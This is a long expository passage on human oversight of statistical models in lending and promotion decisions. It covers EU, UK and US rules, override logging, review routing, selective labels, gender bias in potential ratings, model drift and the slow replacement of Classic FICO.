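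The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

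These duties, which now start in December 2027, do not require a person to approve every loan. Article 26 also lets a bank meet its duty to monitor the system by following existing governance rules for banks. The strongest new duty is to suspend the system and notify the authorities if the bank has reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

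In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which leaves out many smaller lenders. The board approves the framework for managing models and decides how much model risk the bank will accept, and a named senior manager takes overall responsibility. That gives the regulator someone to question, though a manager responsible for hundreds of models may never have thought about the definition of default used in one of them.

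Earnest's green-card rule would fall outside the American definition of a model, and the AI Act generally does not cover rules written entirely by people. The British regulator asks banks to consider applying parts of their model controls to important and complex decision rules, but this one may be too simple. The EBA's guidelines are the most likely to catch it because they cover the criteria a bank uses to grant credit as well as its models, but someone at the bank would still have to read the rule and object to it.

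### Recording views and reasons

A committee can take its first control from the BancaMia trial, where members made more decisions when they had to commit to a view before seeing a score. The bank's software could enforce this by hiding the score until an officer has entered her own view. Entering it takes a minute or two, which is reasonable for a loan that goes to a committee but perhaps not for every small application. Some officers will write "seems fine" or guess the score from the file, but the bank will still have a record of what officers wrote before they saw the score.

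Anyone who departs from the score should write down a reason that a colleague can check later, such as "Missed payments from March to May during a hospital stay, discharge letter on file, none since", rather than a general judgment like "Strong applicant".

The bank should sort these reasons, because they call for different responses. If the data were wrong, the bank should correct them and look for other applicants with the same error. If the model lacked a fact, the bank could add a question to its form. If the officer only weighed the recorded facts differently, the bank should examine her decisions more closely, since people who do this tend to perform worse than a model.

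The form needs a separate category for mercy. An officer may agree that the bus driver's risk is 14% and still want to lend to him because he was ill. If the form accepts only factual reasons, she may invent one, and anyone who studies the log later will learn something false about what predicts repayment. She can record her real reason if the board has allowed a fixed number of such loans. At an expected cost of $120 each, ten a month would cost the bank $1,200.

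Without such a log, anyone who wants to know how staff used their discretion has to infer it from messages or loan amounts, as happened at Earnest and Credit2B.

### An owner for the cut-off and the power to suspend

The person who enters the cut-off into the system may regard it as the committee's decision, while the committee may regard it as part of the model. A bank can avoid this confusion by naming one owner who must be able to explain the cut-off, though the owner need not choose it alone. The board could approve a range and the model committee could confirm that the estimated risks are accurate, while the owner would keep a record of what the bank counted as a gain and a loss.

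Without that record, nobody can tell when the cut-off is no longer justified. Suppose the bank set it at 10% because it gains $300 on a good loan and loses $2,700 on a bad one. If higher funding costs reduce the gain to $240, the cut-off should fall to about 8.2%. An owner who has the original calculation can notice this, and can also say whether the calculation included harm to borrowers.

Some problems cannot wait for the owner's next review. Suppose a credit bureau changes its file format on a Friday, and a lender's model starts counting every mortgage as a missed payment. By Monday afternoon, loan officers have noticed odd refusals, but the model committee does not meet for three weeks. Someone on duty needs the authority to suspend the model for a few days, after which the committee can confirm or reverse the suspension.

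People will hesitate to use that authority if doing so stops all lending. The bank therefore needs a tested fallback, such as an older scorecard for small loans and human decisions on larger ones. It should also find the people the model refused over the weekend. The OCC's framework covers this kind of repair, and Legal 500 reports that a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independently verify that the repair is complete.

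### Which cases go to people

Many lenders refer applications that score close to the cut-off to human reviewers, as German banks do with yellow-light applications. This rule is easy to administer, but a reviewer will not necessarily learn anything useful about an application just because its score is close. A bank should instead choose applications for review by how likely a review is to change the decision and how much that change would be worth.

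Suppose three applicants each carry the same $300 gain and $2,700 loss as before, and reviewing an application costs $25. The first applicant belongs to a large, well-understood group in which 10% default, and no available fact separates those who will repay from those who won't. The second has an unusual file. Her 10% is an average of two possibilities, and a phone call would show which is true. The third is the bus driver, and we assume that one in four people with his record had a temporary illness that a letter could prove.

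| Applicant | Score | What a review could reveal | Expected gain from the review | Gain after the $25 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary borderline case | 10% | Nothing | $0 | −$25 |
| Unusual file | 10% | Risk is 4% or 16%, equally likely | $90 | $65 |
| Bus driver | 14% | Risk is 5% (one chance in four) or 17% | $37.50 | $12.50 |

A loan to the second applicant is worth $180 to the bank if her risk is 4%. The review lets the bank lend to her only in that case, so reviewing her gains the bank half of the $180, or $90, on average. A loan to the driver is worth $150 if his risk is 5%, so reviewing him gains the bank a quarter of that, or $37.50, on average. A rule that sent scores between 8% and 12% to a reviewer would waste the reviewer's time on the first applicant and miss the driver.

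Statisticians call uncertainty "epistemic" if more information could reduce it and "aleatoric" if it could not. A lender can look for epistemic uncertainty by training several versions of its model on different samples of past loans. If the versions put the same woman's risk of default at 4%, 9% and 16%, the lender probably has little data on people like her, and a person should review her application.

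This method would miss the bus driver. None of the versions has data on hospital stays, so they could all give him the same 14%. For cases like his, the lender has to ask about known gaps in its data, such as the reasons for missed payments. It should also send reviewers a random sample of the remaining applications, including those whose scores clearly lead to refusal, because neither method will find a gap that nobody has thought of.

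Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer also burdens applicants. Young people and recent immigrants often have little credit history, so they would face more questions, longer waits and more exposure to a biased reviewer than others would. Refusing them automatically would be worse, because they would lose a loan because they lack records rather than because of any sign of risk. The calculations above count only the bank's money. If the bank gave some weight to what a loan is worth to a good borrower, it would review more refusals.

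### Reading an override report

Suppose a bank sends 1,000 applications to its reviewers, along with the model's recommendations. Two years later the risk manager gets this report.

| Score recommended | Reviewer decided | Applications | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Approval (low-side override) | 40 | 3 |
| Refusal | Refusal | 160 | Unknown |
| Approval | Approval | 780 | 39 |
| Approval | Refusal (high-side override) | 20 | Unknown |

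The reviewers approved 40 of the 200 recommended refusals, and three of those borrowers (7.5%) defaulted. At a gain of $300 for each good loan and a loss of $2,700 for each default, the overrides made $3,000. One more default would have erased that profit, and two more would have led to a $3,000 loss. The manager may therefore be wrong to conclude that the overrides worked just because the default rate was below the 10% cut-off.

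Forty loans are too few to estimate the default rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 20.4%. If the reviewers' choices carried a 10% risk of default, there would still be a 42% chance of three or fewer defaults, and at a 15% risk the chance would be 13%. To measure a rate of about 7.5% to within 2.5 percentage points, the bank would need roughly 430 such loans, and some of the reviewers would probably have left by the time it had them.

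The manager can judge whether the loans were worth making by comparing the default rate with the cut-off. To find out whether the reviewers had useful information that the model lacked, she needs to compare the defaults with the model's own forecast for those 40 people. If the model estimated a 14% risk for each of them, it predicted between five and six defaults, so three is encouraging. But even if that estimate was right, three or fewer would occur by luck about 17% of the time.

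The figures also don't justify a more lenient cut-off. The reviewers chose the 40 applicants they approved because something about them looked promising, so the 160 they turned down might have done much worse. With a sample this small, the reviewers' stated reasons may be more informative than the default rate. For example, if 25 of the 40 approvals followed a correction to the applicant's data, the bank has found a fault in its data whether or not those borrowers repay.

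The 20 high-side overrides have no default rate because the bank observes repayment only on loans it makes, a problem known as selective labels. It therefore can't use defaults to judge the reviewers' reasons for refusing these applicants. The bank could ask a second reviewer to decide the cases without seeing the first refusal, or approve a small random share of them and track repayment. It might also check credit bureau files later to see whether the applicants repaid other lenders. That evidence is weaker because the most reliable applicants are more likely to have found another loan, and its terms may have been different.

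### The reviewer who never disagrees

Suppose a reviewer has handled 500 cases without an override. If about 2% of the cases she receives call for one, she should have made around ten, and the chance of her making none would be roughly one in 24,000, which is reason to investigate. But if only one case in 500 calls for an override, there was a 37% chance that she would see none. She may have received the easy files, or files with no information beyond what the model had used.

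The bank may also be at fault. The loan officer may have no time to telephone applicants, or her manager may question every decision that departs from the model's recommendation, and no others. Before blaming her, the bank should compare her with colleagues who received cases at random from the same queue, and check how long she spent on each file.

A record of a committee member's views before she saw the model's scores would help more than an ordinary override log. Suppose she and a colleague each finished 500 cases with no overrides. Her first view matched the model's in 490 cases, and she changed her mind in the other ten. His first view differed from the model's in 120 cases, and he deferred to it every time. He looks much more like someone with automation bias, but the override log would be the same for both.

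The bank can also slip test files into the queue, each containing a deliberate mistake, such as a severance payment recorded as no income. If a reviewer with few or no overrides finds 17 of 20 mistakes, the model was probably right about the cases she saw. If she finds only two, the bank should give her more time and training and test her again. It should not set a minimum number of overrides, because a reviewer who must make ten will do so even if the applicants' circumstances don't justify them.

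## Promotion decisions

A bank can test its reviewers by planting mistakes in their queues, because it knows the right answer to each test file. An employer choosing a store manager cannot run the same test because it does not know who would do best in the higher post. The evidence about that will come from other managers, sometimes the same ones who made the choice.

### Why promotion is harder to score than credit

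An employer's only record of how well someone manages is usually a rating, whereas a lender records a missed payment regardless of what the loan officer thought of the borrower. A model trained on ratings learns to predict managers' opinions, and the employer then checks its accuracy against more of these ratings.

Suppose two groups of employees perform equally well, at 3.5 on a five-point scale, but managers give the second group an average rating of 3.0. When next year's ratings arrive, a model that predicts 3.0 for the second group will look accurate, while a model that predicts 3.5 will seem to overestimate by half a point. An employer that picks the model that best matches the ratings will therefore pick the one that reproduces the managers' bias.

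Employers also have less evidence to learn from than lenders. A lender may see how thousands of loans turn out each year, but a firm might appoint a head of logistics once in six years, and it never sees how the people it passed over would have done. The requirements may also change between vacancies, as when a shop that needed a manager to cut costs now needs one who can stop its staff from leaving. A lender can approve everyone who meets its cut-off, but a firm can give a vacancy to only one person, so any error in a candidate's favour counts against her rivals.

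### Ratings, predictions and calibration committees

Some promotion scores describe only the past year, such as sales against a target or a supervisor's rating. Skill-inference software estimates what an employee can do from job titles, training records and documents. Other scores predict "potential", meaning how much someone could contribute later, perhaps in a bigger job. Language models have also begun to draft the written reviews that go with the scores. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase started letting staff use its in-house model for this, according to the Financial Times. As with model-drafted credit memos, a committee may not be able to tell from the prose which managers have evidence for their claims.

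One of the most common tools, the "Nine Box" grid, needs no model. A supervisor rates each employee low, medium or high on past performance and again on potential. In *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2022) describe such assessments as nearly ubiquitous in large organisations and note that personnel software from Workday, SAP and others includes the grid. Although the ratings are opinions, they work like scores. At the retail chain in the study, managers with a vacancy often asked the personnel department for a list of people with strong ratings.

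Before ratings become final, many employers have managers meet as a calibration committee to compare their ratings and try to apply the same standard. If one manager has rated eight of her ten staff "high" and another only two, the committee can ask both for examples to support their ratings. It cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the first manager is lenient or has the better team, and a fixed quota of high ratings would penalize her staff if the team is better.

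Calibration is also much better at finding disagreements between managers than at finding habits they share. If all the managers underrate the same kind of employee, their ratings already match, so there is no disagreement to find. All the ratings in the study had been through calibration meetings, which the retail chain held in each district without quotas. The chain told the researchers that these meetings rarely changed a rating.

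### The "potential" study

Benson and colleagues analysed 29,809 management-track employees at the chain from 2011 to 2015. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating but 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential. About 11.0% of women were promoted each year, compared with 12.6% of men.

Potential ratings predicted promotion more strongly than performance ratings did. Moving from a medium to a high potential rating was associated with an increase of about nine percentage points in an employee's annual chance of promotion, compared with about three for the same move in performance rating. Differences in potential ratings accounted for roughly half of the promotion gap between men and women, or a third after adjusting for performance, age, length of service, race and location.

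Women's later results suggest that their potential ratings were too low. Among employees with the same performance and potential ratings, women received higher performance ratings than men a year later, even after being promoted, and were less likely to leave the firm. Their supervisors still gave them lower potential ratings again the following year.

The researchers also looked at people who were only just promoted. Whatever her merits, an employee is more likely to be promoted when posts like hers are opening across the company, so the researchers used promotion rates for the same job at other sites to identify people who would not have been promoted in a year with fewer openings. Women in this group later outperformed the men, which suggests that the chain had held women to a higher standard.

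The comparison is weak because "later performance" was itself a manager's rating. If supervisors inflated women's ratings to flatter them, the comparison would mislead. The researchers reply that employees never saw these ratings, so flattery would have been pointless, and that among the chain's sales staff, whose sales could be counted, women sold about 6% more than men. But the sales staff were not on the management track, and a one-year follow-up could not test the judgment of a supervisor who used "potential" to mean the potential to become chief executive.

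Women took promotions in another state at a rate 62% below the average employee's, and potential ratings explained only 12% of that difference. For promotions within a state, which were 90% of the total, the gap was 10% and the ratings explained 77% of it.

Benson and colleagues name stereotyping and strategic retention as the two causes in the summary that accompanies their published data. Strategic retention is the more surprising. Men who saw a colleague promoted ahead of them were much more likely to quit than women in the same position. Supervisors rated men as the greater "risk of loss", and employees with a high risk of loss later received higher potential ratings. The rating therefore partly reflected who might quit, so a model trained to predict it would learn to favour people who seem ready to leave.

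Dropping the ratings would have had a drawback, because they helped to predict performance. The researchers estimated the effects of two other policies, keeping the total number of promotions the same.

| Policy | Gap in annual promotion rates | Expected performance of those promoted |
|---|---|---|
| The chain's actual policy | 1.7 points | Baseline |
| Ignore potential and gender | 0.6 points | Lower |
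| Raise potential by one step for women with top performance ratings | None | Higher |

The last row shows that a biased rating can contain useful information, but a firm could not simply adopt the policy in that row. The researchers point out that supervisors who knew women would receive extra points could lower women's ratings in advance. US law would also probably forbid an employer to add points for women only.

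This is direct evidence about promotion, though it comes from one retailer more than a decade ago and no algorithm was involved. It matters for algorithms because an employer would train one on records like these.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

The closest field study of managers departing from a score when choosing staff is about hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After a site adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer. This was a large benefit because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were spent in paid training.

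The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers went against the test. If four green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs and a manager hires one of each, she has passed over three greens for a yellow, which counts as three exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made eight exceptions, the most possible, so her exception rate is three-eighths, or 38%. The average in the study was 22%.

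Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Workers chosen by managers at the 10th percentile of exception rates stayed about 15% longer than those chosen by managers at the 90th. The firms did not grant discretion at random. The data also did not show job offers, so some "exceptions" may have been cases in which a green applicant turned down an offer. That is a less likely explanation for the shorter stays, because some green and yellow applicants who were first passed over for a red one were hired from the same pool later, and they stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicant did. Managers do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for faster work either, because exceptions brought no measurable gain in output per hour where the firms recorded it.

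The result is a reason to be wary of confident managers, but it applies only partly to promotion. These recruiters had met the applicants briefly and would not supervise them, and each worker did one simple task alone. A manager considering an internal candidate may have watched her for years and know how she treats colleagues. Hoffman and colleagues say that private knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

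The score also differed because the test's makers had matched applicants' answers with how workers later performed, which gave it information independent of the recruiters. A promotion model trained on past promotions is based on earlier managers' decisions, so a manager who overrules it may be correcting her predecessors' mistakes.

### An admissions office with two scores

College admissions resemble promotion in another way, because the people deciding want several things at once and nobody can say afterwards which decision was correct. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university. They trained two models to predict the university's admission decisions, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave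 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of one to ten.

Admissions officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random for each application. Where the scores differed, about 4.4% of applicants got in when officers saw the higher one and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but even a one-point increase, from 4% to 5%, would raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

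A score might have just as little effect on a promotion committee that treats it as these officers did. The university presented its score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, and did not admit or eliminate anyone by score alone. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers ignored the scores or took them seriously but discounted small differences. They also compared one score with another, so they did not test whether having a score at all changed decisions.

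The finding is least reassuring for an employer that shortlists by score. Officers at the university could overrule a low score because they had the applicant's file. A promotion committee that sees only the top ten names cannot overrule the score of the eleventh candidate, however independent its members are.

### The law on automated promotion decisions

The EU's AI Act, as adopted, lists as high-risk those AI systems meant for decisions on promotion or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the European Commission interprets this category broadly in its 2026 draft guidelines, whose examples include tools that only support a promotion decision.

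Keeping a human in charge is therefore not enough to take a system out of the category. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that human involvement counts only as evidence that the system does a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work or improves work a person has already finished. An employer might argue that a language model that tidies a completed review qualifies, but would struggle to argue this for a system that predicts an employee's potential. The exception excludes systems that profile people, and EU law treats predicting someone's performance at work from personal data as profiling.

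The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 also covers employment systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. From that date, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before they start using such a system. Until then, an employee ruled out for promotion by a computer alone can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but it is little help if a committee made the final choice. Since February 2025, employers in the EU have generally not been allowed to use AI to infer emotions at work, such as an employee's enthusiasm from her face or voice.

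California has two sets of rules that cover automated promotion decisions. Since October 2025, its Civil Rights Council has explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated systems that make or help make employment decisions, including promotions. Employers must keep the related records for four years, so an employee who sues has something to examine. The state's privacy agency has written separate rules for larger businesses, which must comply by 1 January 2027 for systems already in use. These require notice before an automated promotion decision, an explanation on request and, in general, either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person. But the privacy rules apply only when the technology replaces human decision-making or comes close to it. They do not apply if a reviewer understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to change the result.

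Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell staff when they use AI in promotion decisions. It also bars uses that have a discriminatory effect. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace discretion in hiring or promotion. The city interprets "substantially assist or replace" narrowly, so a committee that gives a score no more weight than its other evidence can fall outside the law.

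It is not clear that any of these special rules would have covered the retail chain's grid, because supervisors filled it in themselves. Ordinary discrimination law applied, but an employee who never saw her rating would have had trouble using that law. An employer can therefore have more duties when it uses a statistical model than when it relies on the biased opinions that such a model might be built from.

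### When the firm decides to value mentoring

Suppose a software firm trains a model on ten years of its own promotions. Staff who led product launches usually moved up, so the model gives ten points for each point of performance rating and eight for each launch led. One engineer has a rating of four and led three launches, which gives him 64 points. A colleague with the same rating led one launch, which gives her 48 points, and spent much of her time teaching new staff, several of whom now run teams. The firm shortlists people with 60 points or more.

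The launches may reflect opportunity as much as ability. *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, by Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, examined more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that appointments to lead project teams were crucial in explaining why women early in their careers won fewer promotions. If the software firm gave its launches to the same few people, its model now adds to the advantage they already had.

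The firm then decides that it has too few people who can train others and that mentoring should count, but it has never recorded who mentored whom.

| What the firm wants | What the committee can do at its next meeting | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Give credit for mentoring | Agree how much it should matter | Nothing, because it has no data on mentoring |
| Find out who mentored | Ask the junior staff who taught them | Nothing, until someone records the answers |
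| Count launches for less | Agree to do so | Nothing, unless someone changes the weight by hand |

Retraining would not solve this, because past promotions reflect what the firm used to reward, and it has only just decided to reward mentoring. Even if the firm could reconstruct ten years of mentoring records, its old committees gave no credit for mentoring, so the model would learn that it did nothing for a person's chances. The model might even learn that mentors did worse, since mentoring took time away from launches.

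Someone could manually add up to 20 points for mentoring, and the second engineer would then lead by 68 to 64. This would write people's judgement about what matters into the score. The committee can make the same judgement without waiting for any data, provided it also stops using the old shortlist, which omits her.

### Judgement and favouritism

This flexibility is the best argument for leaving promotion to people, and it is stronger here than in credit because employers' goals change more often than lenders' goal of being repaid. But it also allows favouritism. A manager told that mentoring now counts may exaggerate how much of it her preferred candidate has done. Managers may also underrate strong subordinates to avoid losing them. Benson and colleagues cite research on this "talent hoarding", and one such study found that it held women back more than men.

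Vague criteria make gender bias easier. National Affairs reprints the abstract of a study of a real talent review, in which assumptions about passion helped men get into high-potential programmes even when their performance was good but not exceptional. Changing the raters may not help much. At the retail chain, the gender gap in potential ratings was smaller under female managers, but they gave lower ratings to both men and women.

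So the evidence supports human judgement about what the post requires more than a manager's general impression of who has potential. A committee could settle the criteria before it sees any names, and replace "high potential" with a prediction that can be checked later, such as whether this person could run a store of 40 staff next year. Junior staff could say who taught them, which is harder for a manager to invent. The personnel department could then compare each manager's predictions with what happened, and tell her whether the women she rated "low" keep outperforming the men she rated "medium". Supervisors at the chain made this kind of mistake year after year, although their files contained the ratings that would have revealed it.

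## How criteria are revised once they are in a model

The retail chain's files held the ratings that would have shown supervisors their mistake. A lender that wrongly refuses people doesn't have even that.

Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to people who change jobs often. It learned this from loans made when most such people had lost their previous job. Local hospitals have since begun to hire nurses on six-month contracts, and these nurses move between posts without a gap in pay. In one year the lender refuses 300 of them. The model estimates each nurse's risk of default at 20%, but their true risk is 8%, below the lender's cut-off of 10%.

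### From a complaint to a new model

To correct a faulty criterion in a model, someone has to notice the fault, find evidence of it, get authority to change the model, make the change, test the new version and put it into use. The attempt can fail at any of these steps.

The lender's monthly reports won't help anyone notice the problem, because they compare predicted and actual defaults only among people who got loans, and the model may predict those accurately. The person most likely to notice is a clerk who has taken the same complaint from five nurses. If her complaints form has no box for it, nothing in the lender's records will connect the five calls.

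A data scientist who is persuaded to review how a credit model treats contract nurses still needs permission to change it. The lender may rent the model from a vendor that updates it once a year for all its customers. If the lender owns the model, its model committee will probably ask for proof that contract nurses repay, and the lender can't get that proof without lending to them.

The obvious change, dropping the variable that counts job changes, could leave the nurses' scores almost the same after retraining. The model may also use the number of months in the current job and the number of employers who have paid into the applicant's account, and it could rely on those instead.

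The new version then has to pass tests on past loans, few of which went to contract nurses. It may do slightly worse than the old one, because frequent job changes still predict default among other borrowers. A lender that has not agreed how large a drop in performance to accept could get stuck here, as Upstart and its monitor did.

Putting the new version into use means updating the software, the reason codes and the staff instructions. Someone should also write to the 300 nurses, who have no other way of knowing that the lender would now approve them.

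### Evidence about the people a lender refused

Because of selective labels, the lender has few repayment records for people like the nurses, and those few may be misleading. Suppose loan officers approved 20 contract nurses as exceptions after talking to them, and one defaulted. That 5% default rate covers only nurses who impressed an officer, and the other 300 might default more often.

Lenders often try to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and adding the estimates to the data. A simple version uses the model's own predictions. It would label 60 of the 300 nurses as defaulters and 240 as good borrowers, then retrain the model on them as if they were real loans. Only about 24 would actually have defaulted, so the lender now has 300 extra cases that appear to confirm its mistake. More careful versions use data on approved applicants with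 similar records, or credit bureau files that show how refused applicants repaid other lenders. How well these versions work depends on how closely those people resemble the refused applicants, which the lender doesn't know.

The direct method is to approve some refused applicants at random. Suppose the lender approves 30 of the nurses, gains $300 on each loan that is repaid and loses $2,700 on each default.

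| True risk of default | Expected result of the 30 loans | Chance of two or fewer defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $1,800 gain | 57% |
| 12% | $1,800 loss | 28% |
| 20%, as the model predicts | $9,000 loss | 4% |

Two or fewer defaults would be good evidence that the model's 20% estimate is too high, but would not show that the nurses are worth lending to, because the same result is quite likely at a risk of 12%. The trial could also hide a real mistake in the model, since even if the true risk is 8%, there is a 43% chance of three or more defaults. The lender would break even with three and lose money with four, and a sceptical manager would feel that the model was right. Even lending to all 300 would leave some uncertainty. If 24 defaulted, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true risk would run from roughly 5% to 12%.

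A lender that counts only its own money may have good reason not to run the trial. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the true risk is 8% and otherwise believes the model, it can expect to lose $7,920 on the trial. Approving 300 such nurses a year would earn it $18,000 if the risk is 8%, so a one in ten chance of that is worth $1,800 a year. Even a trial that gave a certain answer would take more than four years to pay for itself. The calculation leaves out the 276 or so nurses a year who would have repaid but are refused loans. A regulator, or a lender that gives their interests some weight, could reasonably want the trial anyway.

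Random approval can harm borrowers too. If the model is right, about six of the 30 will default, and debt collectors may pursue them. Smaller loans would limit the damage, but people may treat a small loan differently from a large one, as Moonshot's customers in Kenya did.

### When the world moves away from the data

The nurses are a case of drift, the loss of a model's accuracy as conditions change from those in the data it was fitted on. Some drift shows up quickly. If the share of applicants with three recent employers rises from 5% to 15%, the lender can see it in this month's applications. But if those applicants become more or less likely to repay, the lender finds out only from their repayments, a year or more later, and only if it lends to them.

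Retraining on newer loans helps if the world changes slowly, but the pandemic was a much harsher test. *When Models Fail*, an unpublished paper (Khoei, 2025), compares how well people and automated systems coped with it in US car lending. Firms that sell securities backed by car loans must report each loan to the US securities regulator, including whether a person or a computer approved it. At Nissan's finance company, the chance that a computer made the decision jumped by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumped by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. A borrower who scores 721 is much like one who scores 719, so a sudden difference in defaults at the threshold probably comes from how the lender decided.

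Khoei compared 179,968 loans that were made from 2018 to 2022 and fell within 20 points of these thresholds. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates, but afterwards automated loans did worse. She also compared lenders that automate everything with lenders that use both methods.

| Time since the loan | Relative rise in defaults on automated loans near the thresholds | Average default rate of the loans near the thresholds | Relative rise in defaults at fully automated lenders |
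|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 0.3% | 1.2 points |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4% | 1.9 points |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.7% | 2.6 points |

The estimates near the thresholds are hard to accept as stated, since 14.3 points is more than five times the average default rate. After adjustments, crossing a threshold raised the chance of an automated decision by only about eight points. The method divides a small gap in defaults by that small increase, which also magnifies any flaw in the comparison. The estimates for whole lenders are more believable in size, but those lenders differed in other ways, such as the kind of customer they served. At fully automated lenders, the damage fell mainly on borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value.

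An earlier draft from July 2025, also called *When Models Fail* (2025), used only 13,924 loans and reached partly different results. In that draft, automated decisions did better than human ones before the pandemic, but their relative performance then worsened by 6.3 points, which left them 1.8 points behind. In both versions, automated decisions got worse relative to human ones.

The September paper reports that, compared with automated loans, the loans underwriters approved became smaller and shorter, but the July draft reports no significant change in loan terms. Khoei infers that underwriters knew government support was temporarily inflating credit scores and could guess which industries were about to lay people off. Neither version has direct evidence of what underwriters were thinking. The study is therefore moderate evidence that underwriters adapted faster, but weak evidence of how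 they did it. It also covers only loans that lenders made, so it can't show whether underwriters turned away people who would have repaid.

The gap later narrowed, as it would if the models were gradually retrained on pandemic data. Lenders with underwriters could not use them much more. Their automated share fell by only 2.6 percentage points, and Khoei points to a shortage of trained staff. She also suggests that lenders needed the CFPB's approval for major changes to their rules, but cites nothing to support this.

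Online lenders to small businesses had even fewer ways to judge applicants without a model. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, found that credit on one lending platform collapsed in March 2020, although demand had doubled. Most of the lenders cut back sharply or stopped lending. Ben-David and colleagues explain that these lenders relied strictly on hard data. A lender that distrusts its model and has no other way to judge applicants can protect itself only by refusing them.

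### When a score changes the people who use it

Lenders' reliance on scores before the 2008 financial crisis changed what the scores meant, whereas the pandemic would have happened whatever lenders did with their models.

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studies US subprime mortgages that lenders made from 1997 to 2006 and sold on to investors. A borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but almost 50% by 2006. Lenders had come to set interest rates largely by the numbers that investors could see.

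A lender that keeps a loan bears the loss if the borrower defaults, so it has reason to pay an officer to find out whether the borrower's job is secure. Investors can't verify what she finds and won't pay more for it, so a lender that sells the loan saves money by not asking. Suppose 100 applicants have a FICO score of 620, and 15 of them would default. An officer calls them and screens out ten of the 15, along with five who would have repaid. The lender makes 85 loans and has five defaults, about 6%. If it stops calling and lends to all 100, the default rate rises to 15%. A model fitted on the earlier loans will still predict 6%, because the applicants' scores are the same.

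A model that Rajan and colleagues fitted on loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults on later loans, and the error grew as lenders sold more of their mortgages. The error was largest where a loan officer's knowledge would have mattered most, among borrowers with low credit scores, little paperwork and large loans relative to the value of the house. As a check, they fitted a model on the earliest loans with little paperwork and tested it on those from 1999 and 2000, before sales to investors took off, and its errors averaged about zero.

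Falling house prices don't fully explain the model's failure. The model also failed on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising, and about half of the error remained after the researchers allowed for house prices and kept refitting the model on recent loans. These adjustments removed the other half, which therefore had other causes, and default models have also failed when private firms packaged almost no mortgages into securities. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), calls the model's failure a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical pattern can break down when people change their behaviour in response to a new policy.

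The finding is a problem for any lender that replaces its officers with a model. If the model learned from loans that officers had screened, its predictions partly reflect their screening, and it may no longer be accurate once they are gone.

Borrowers also adapt. Suppose 1,000 people who buy birdseed default 4% of the time and everyone else defaults 12% of the time. If the pattern becomes known and 500 of the riskier people start buying birdseed, the group's default rate rises to 6.7%, but the model still predicts 4%. The lender will find out when the loans go bad. Adaptation can also be honest. A nurse who learns that job changes count against her might name the agency that places her as her only employer. Her answer would be true and describe her finances better, but it would no longer measure the same thing as the answers used to fit the model.

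### Replacing an old mortgage score

An old scoring model can stay in use for years even when everyone agrees that a better one exists. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy most conventional US mortgages from lenders and package them into securities, so the industry uses whatever credit score they require. For decades they accepted only one, an old version now known as Classic FICO. According to a fact sheet from their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), work on modernising the requirement began in 2014.

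In 2018 Congress required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to validate and approve a credit score model through a formal process before making its score a condition of buying a loan (Federal Register, 2019). According to the official history, FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), the regulator finished its rule in 2019 but did not approve two newer models until October 2022. These were FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company that the three main credit bureaus set up. Both use information such as rent payments and, unlike Classic FICO, track how a borrower's balances change over time.

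The technical question was answered by 2022. According to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*, the agency first aimed to switch in early 2024 but delayed the change after objections from the industry and members of Congress. It moved the date to late 2025, then withdrew that date in January 2025 without setting another.

Contracts were part of the difficulty. Lenders sell mortgages under detailed selling guides, which did not include the new models until April 2026. Fees, mortgage insurers' requirements and underwriting software also refer to particular scores. A fee schedule that charges more below 680 has to be checked, and perhaps rewritten, when a different formula produces the scores.

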